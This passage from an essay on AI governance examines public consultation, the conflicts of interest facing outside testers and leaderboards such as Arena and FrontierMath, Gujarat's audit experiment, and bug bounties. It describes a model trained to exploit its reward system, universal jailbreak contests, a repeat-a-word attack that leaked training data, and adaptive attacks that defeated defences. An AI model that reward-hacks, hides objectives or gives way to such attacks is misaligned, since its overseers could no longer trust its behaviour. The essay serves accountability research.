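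More often, an organiser controls the questions by leaving some out. The Polis participants could propose rules for a chatbot, but not decide whether Anthropic should release it. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and other companies worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to consult a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users find them most valuable. Both are useful for product design, but they assume that companies will build the agents. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

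Letting participants add questions helps if the organiser can't remove the inconvenient ones. An independent moderator could remove questions based on published criteria and keep a public list of the removals.

### Holding developers to the results

A developer can also adopt only the results that suit it. Suppose the public supports ten proposals, six of which the developer had already planned. The developer can announce that it adopted 60 per cent of the public's proposals, although the consultation changed nothing. A company could also advertise that 58 per cent of Global Dialogues participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. It could leave out that only 28 per cent thought AI should override established rules or authorities when it calculates a better outcome.

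If the developer publishes its acceptance rule before voting starts, it can't adjust the cut-off after seeing the results. For example, it could promise to adopt any principle with at least 70 per cent support in every opinion group. But it would then be committing to principles it hasn't seen, including unsafe or contradictory ones. It could reserve the right to refuse principles for a few stated reasons, such as law and safety, but a broad enough definition of safety would let it refuse almost anything.

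A commitment to answer each proposal is less risky for the developer, because it may still refuse a proposal if it explains why in public. It should also say which accepted proposals it had already planned. American government agencies have a similar duty to respond to significant public comments on new regulations, and courts can overturn a regulation if the response is inadequate. Nobody has that power over a developer's voluntary promise, so the developer could give empty replies. Even so, the public could more easily see which proposals it had refused.

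Random selection and payment improve the quality of the advice, while acceptance rules and public answers affect whether the developer follows it. A binding rule gives organised groups more reason to get their members into the exercise, so a developer that adopts one needs random selection even more.

### Legitimacy and power

*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues that involving the public could help governments and companies rebuild the legitimacy they have lost. The planner Sherry Arnstein made the classic objection in 1969, when she classed consultation as tokenism if nothing guarantees that those in power will act on it. The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI fit her description, because each company decided what to do with the results. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who reviewed Claude's 2026 constitution, said Anthropic had openly acknowledged that the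 document doesn't flow "from the governed" (Harvard Gazette).

Yet giving these participants the final say wouldn't obviously have been more legitimate. OpenAI acknowledges that they judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A thousand people who have each seen at most 20 prompts can give useful advice, but their judgments are a weak basis for rules that affect hundreds of millions of users. To set those rules, participants would need more time, better information and some way for the rest of the public to hold them to account.

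*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of AI labs and national governments. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a developer would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. This would give developers a financial reason to adopt one without legally forcing them to.

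Frazier's council would choose from existing constitutions instead of writing its own. AI labs and research organisations could submit candidates, and members of the public could do so with 100,000 signatures. A lab would not have to change anything if its own constitution was among the three chosen.

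## Incentives of outside testers and ranking platforms

When a developer promises to follow certain rules, or claims that its model is safe, someone else has to check. Outside testers often do this work, but they usually depend on the developer for payment or access.

### The cost of a bad report

A tester that reports honestly may lose its client. A tester that softens its report keeps the client but risks its reputation. Honesty therefore pays when

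p × V < q × L

where p is how much a bad report raises the chance of losing the client, V is the value of that client's future business, q is the chance that someone discovers a softened report, and L is what the tester would then lose. If a client is worth $5 million and a bad report makes it 40 per cent likelier to leave, honesty costs the tester $2 million on average. If exposure would cost $20 million, the chance of discovery has to be above 10 per cent for honesty to pay.

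Unpaid testers can face the same problem because V includes access. A university group may need an unreleased model for its next paper, and the developer can give the model to a friendlier group instead.

Outside testers can also benefit from making models look bad. Striking findings bring attention, and a company that sells safety software gains customers by showing that models are unsafe. If a model fails 1 per cent of the time, a tester who tries 200 prompts should expect about two failures. Publishing those two without mentioning the other 198 makes the model look much worse than it is.

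### Testers who overfit

Testers can also overfit without meaning to favour anyone. Suppose a tester keeps testing with the same 100 attacks that once worked, and the developer has trained its model to resist 95 of them. The tester will report a success rate of 5 per cent, even if new attacks would succeed 40 per cent of the time.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

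Public scoreboards can also narrow the range of failures that testers look for. If a competition counts successful attacks, contestants gain more from 50 variations on an easy trick than from one new kind of failure. PeerBench's contributor score has a similar weakness because it adds up the quality of all a person's tests. Contestants also have little reason to look for harms that take months to appear, such as a chatbot gradually encouraging a user's delusions, because they can't demonstrate them in a single session.

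### Arena's customers

Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with. Its paid service started in September 2025 and reached annualised revenue of $30 million by December. Arena announced in June 2026 that this had passed $100 million. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

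Arena's revenue is less secure than the figure suggests because customers pay for what they use, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). A lab that dislikes its rank could spend less without cancelling a subscription. But it can't easily move to another public voting site, because Yupp, which The Next Web describes as the only other crowdsourced start-up of this kind, closed in March 2026. Arena's chief executive says it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply people to rate and improve models.

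When Arena launched the service, it promised to rank all public models by the same method, whatever its commercial interests. The company had already argued that staying neutral would always be essential to its business. The argument is reasonable because a ranking that people distrust is worth little to the companies that advertise it. In terms of the formula, Arena would lose a lot if someone caught it favouring a client.

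However, Arena's incentives also depend on the chance of being caught. Arena says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with its public code, but it releases only a fraction of its data. Outsiders could probably detect a false formula more easily than a biased decision about which models to show more often or retire. There is no public evidence that a payment has changed a model's rank. The unequal access that *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported came before the paid service, so payments for that service can't explain it. Arena replied to the paper that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs like xAI or OpenAI.

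Paying customers could gain an advantage even if Arena never favours them. The paid service gives them detailed analysis based on feedback from Arena's community, with samples of the data. A developer that knows why raters disliked its last model can train the next one to please them and earn a higher rank under the ordinary rules. Arena offers flexible pricing to non-profit organisations and makers of open-weight models, which reduces the advantage of having money, but the service will still tend to help the developers who buy it.

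Investors create another possible conflict of interest. TechCrunch (2026) asked in a podcast how Arena's founders could build a neutral benchmark when the companies they rank are also their backers. The funding announcements list no major AI lab as an investor, but both firms that led Arena's October round have invested in such labs. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

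These conflicts matter more now that Arena also ranks models on alignment, including whether they take unauthorised actions or lie about finishing a task. According to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*, Arena says the world needs a neutral third party to measure safety and that it is taking on this role. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking. Their lead isn't in itself a sign of bias, but a buyer has more reason to ask about Arena's customers when it ranks models on honesty than when it ranks them on which answers people like.

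Some of Arena's critics have conflicts of interest too. Surge AI, which competes for the same customers, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them, about the same rate as tossing a coin would produce if each vote named a winner. Arena's voters may be that careless, but Surge profits from saying so, and disagreement alone doesn't show which side was wrong. Willison, an independent software developer, was disappointed that Arena's first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* skipped over how the platform's rules encourage developers to test dozens of models and publish only the best.

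### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written for the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, when no other model had passed 2 per cent. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. ZDNet Korea reports that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems.

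In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch said OpenAI owned those problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch also said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier, and admitted it should have pushed harder for permission.

Epoch holds out the solutions to 50 problems so that it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the problems whose solutions its developer has. But 50 problems are too few to detect a small advantage. If a model's true solve rate is 25 per cent on both groups, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points. A developer with the held-out questions could also pay mathematicians to solve them.

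*The Benchmarks Game* (Emrani, 2025) points out that OpenAI could test its model privately and announce the score before anyone verified it, and mentions a reported verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. ZDNet Korea called the arrangement clear cheating, which goes further than the evidence, because access shows only that OpenAI could have trained on the problems.

Epoch later tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and the released model wasn't the one OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI misused its access, but it shows why the first published result should come from someone other than the funder.

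Emrani proposes banning all financial ties between benchmark makers and the companies they test. He runs Scorecard, a company that sells evaluation tools, so he benefits when people lose confidence in public benchmarks. Under a complete ban, someone else would also have to pay for the work. Mathematicians who can write problems this difficult are expensive, and OpenAI's money presumably helped Epoch hire them.

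### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to fix these conflicts comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting plants there must hire a state-approved auditor to measure their emissions, and they used to choose and pay the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement.

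The experiment included 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the rest, chosen at random, followed new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements soon after the original visits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

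Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 per cent actually did. The new rules made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical difference between plants. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

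Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the false reports can't have come mainly from a lack of skill. In the formula, random assignment and central payment reduced p, because a plant could no longer punish an honest auditor by hiring another. Repeat checks raised q.

The experiment introduced most of these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. If the repeat checks caused most of the effect, an AI programme that copied only the random assignment might achieve very little.

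### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

Developers could fund outside testing through a common pool, contributing in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could pay testers the same fee whatever they find. A fixed fee doesn't reward effort, so the body would have to check the quality of the testers' work. Whoever runs the body would also gain power over testers, which is a problem if they come from a large developer.

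Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable testers. Many laboratories can measure chimney smoke, but far fewer teams can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If six teams are qualified and four have recently worked for the developer, excluding those four leaves only two. The developer would then have a good idea of which team will test its model, and either team might hope for a contract or a job there later.

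One compromise is to randomly assign work that many people can do, such as rerunning a standard test or checking a developer's calculations. For specialised work, an independent body could choose among the few qualified teams and limit how much other business they do with developers. It could also pay to train new teams. In the short term, strict rules against past ties to developers might exclude the people who know most about the models.

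Repeat checks are harder in AI because there is often no correct result to compare them with. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws, and any honest team has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. On average, the first team finds five, and a second finds two or three that the first missed. Fining testers for missed flaws would punish honest teams and could lead them to report every minor oddity as serious.

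A second tester can still check some of the work by rerunning the same prompts on the same model, reading the complete records and recalculating the scores. An organiser can also plant a flaw and see whether testers find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rates its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. A tester who finds nothing may therefore have had too little access, so a check on testers also has to cover what the developer let them see.

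A government can remove some of the conflicts by doing the testing itself. Truong and colleagues give the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests companies' face recognition systems on secret data and publishes detailed results. They rate trust in NIST as high and trust in Scale AI's private rankings as moderate. NIST doesn't need repeat business from the companies it tests, although a government tester can face political pressure.

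Better reports help only if they change what the developer does. Gujarat's regulator had a numerical limit for emissions and could close plants that badly exceeded it. An honest report on an AI model may have much less effect if no limit exists and the developer decides what to do about the findings.

### Bounties for reported flaws

A developer can offer a bounty to anyone who finds a flaw instead of hiring one tester. This brings in people the developer would not have thought to hire, and nobody earns more by finding nothing. But the payment rule affects which flaws people look for.

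| Type of flaw | Hours of work | Chance of success | Reward | Average pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 | 80% | $500 | $200 |
| Severe | 100 | 5% | $15,000 | $7.50 |

In this example, the reward for a severe flaw would have to be $400,000 for testers to earn as much per hour looking for severe flaws as for minor ones. It would be cheaper not to pay for minor flaws, or to pay skilled people for their time and add a bonus for severe flaws.

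Anthropic set a narrow condition for a reward of up to $15,000. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a protected version of Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000, about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours it estimated participants had spent.

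The first group's failure therefore wasn't good evidence that nobody could break the later system. The two versions differed, and the first refused many harmless questions, so the larger number of participants may explain only part of the result. A prize for universal jailbreaks also gives people little reason to report a jailbreak that works on only two of the ten questions, although a real attacker may need only one answer.

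Duplicate reports are another problem. If four equally skilled people look for the same flaw and the developer pays only the first to report it, each is about a quarter as likely to be paid as someone searching alone. People then rush to submit reports with little detail and avoid flaws that others are likely to find. Splitting the reward among everyone who reports the flaw encourages copies. A tester with one rival would get half the reward, but if the tester persuaded three friends to submit the same flaw, the four of them would get four-fifths. Duplicates are also harder to recognise in AI than in ordinary software, because two very different prompts may exploit the same weakness.

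A developer that judges severity after seeing a report can save money by calling a serious flaw minor. Published criteria and an outside panel for appeals would help. *To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 programme for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that tied payment to something easier to check than severity. In the programme, 495 hackers looked for behaviour that the model's documentation failed to warn about, and they earned money if they showed that the documentation needed to change. OLMo's own safety staff sat on the panel that decided, so the developer still had some control over which reports earned payment.

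Testers also need legal protection. Many developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so an honest researcher may lose an account or face legal action. Longpre and colleagues (2024) propose a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. A developer can still abuse this protection by offering it only to testers it likes, and a promise from one company doesn't protect someone who tests another company's model.

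Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the developer about a flaw privately and waits for a fixed period before publishing. The deadline gives the developer time to fix the flaw but stops it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and published 90 days later. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a shared centre that would pass reports to every developer a flaw might affect.

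Some AI bounties don't include a right to publish. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent that answered ten questions about biology and chemistry. It selected the participants and made them sign confidentiality agreements covering their prompts and findings. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish instructions for misusing biology, but it could let participants say how many attacks succeeded and whether it fixed the vulnerabilities, without releasing the prompts.

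### Who chooses, pays, checks and publishes

The cases so far divide these four powers differently.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who checks the tester | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely | Reports go to the regulator |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A common pool | Independent staff, on a random sample | Reports go to the regulator |
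| Arena's paid service | The customer | The customer | The customer, using samples of the feedback | Arena publishes scores for public models only |
| FrontierMath in 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody before the first o3 score | The contract restricted what Epoch could disclose |
| OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see failed tests and early versions of a model that a visitor would miss, and so might be more likely to find problems. They would also depend on the company every day and might come to think like its staff. If the company can choose, pay and dismiss them, it will have the same power over them that Gujarat's plants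 had over their auditors.

An audit law such as Illinois's can stop a developer from avoiding inspection altogether. But audits were compulsory in Gujarat when most of the violations went unreported. To change the incentives, a law also has to take the choice of auditor away from the developer, or at least make it hard for the developer to replace the auditor after a bad report. A contract lasting several years would help, because the auditor could publish bad results without immediately losing the work.

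California's auditor registry can help buyers find qualified auditors, and the threat of removal gives auditors something to lose. But buyers could still choose lenient auditors, as plants could in Gujarat, which also had a list of approved auditors. A registry would do more to prevent this if the state assigned auditors from it at random, or regularly repeated a sample of their work and published how often the results agreed.

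The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This arrangement resembles financial audits at public companies, where a committee of directors chooses the auditor and the company pays. Directors who aren't managers may care more about hidden risks than the people launching a product do, but they still work for the company. In the United States, a separate body with legal authority also inspects public companies' auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so its auditors have weaker protection if a company rejects their findings.

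All four arrangements also need a rule on publication, because a company could give an evaluator full access and still stop the public from learning the findings. The evaluator could show the company a draft and let it remove trade secrets or dangerous details, with an independent person deciding disputes. The company shouldn't be able to remove the conclusion or the list of tests it refused to allow.
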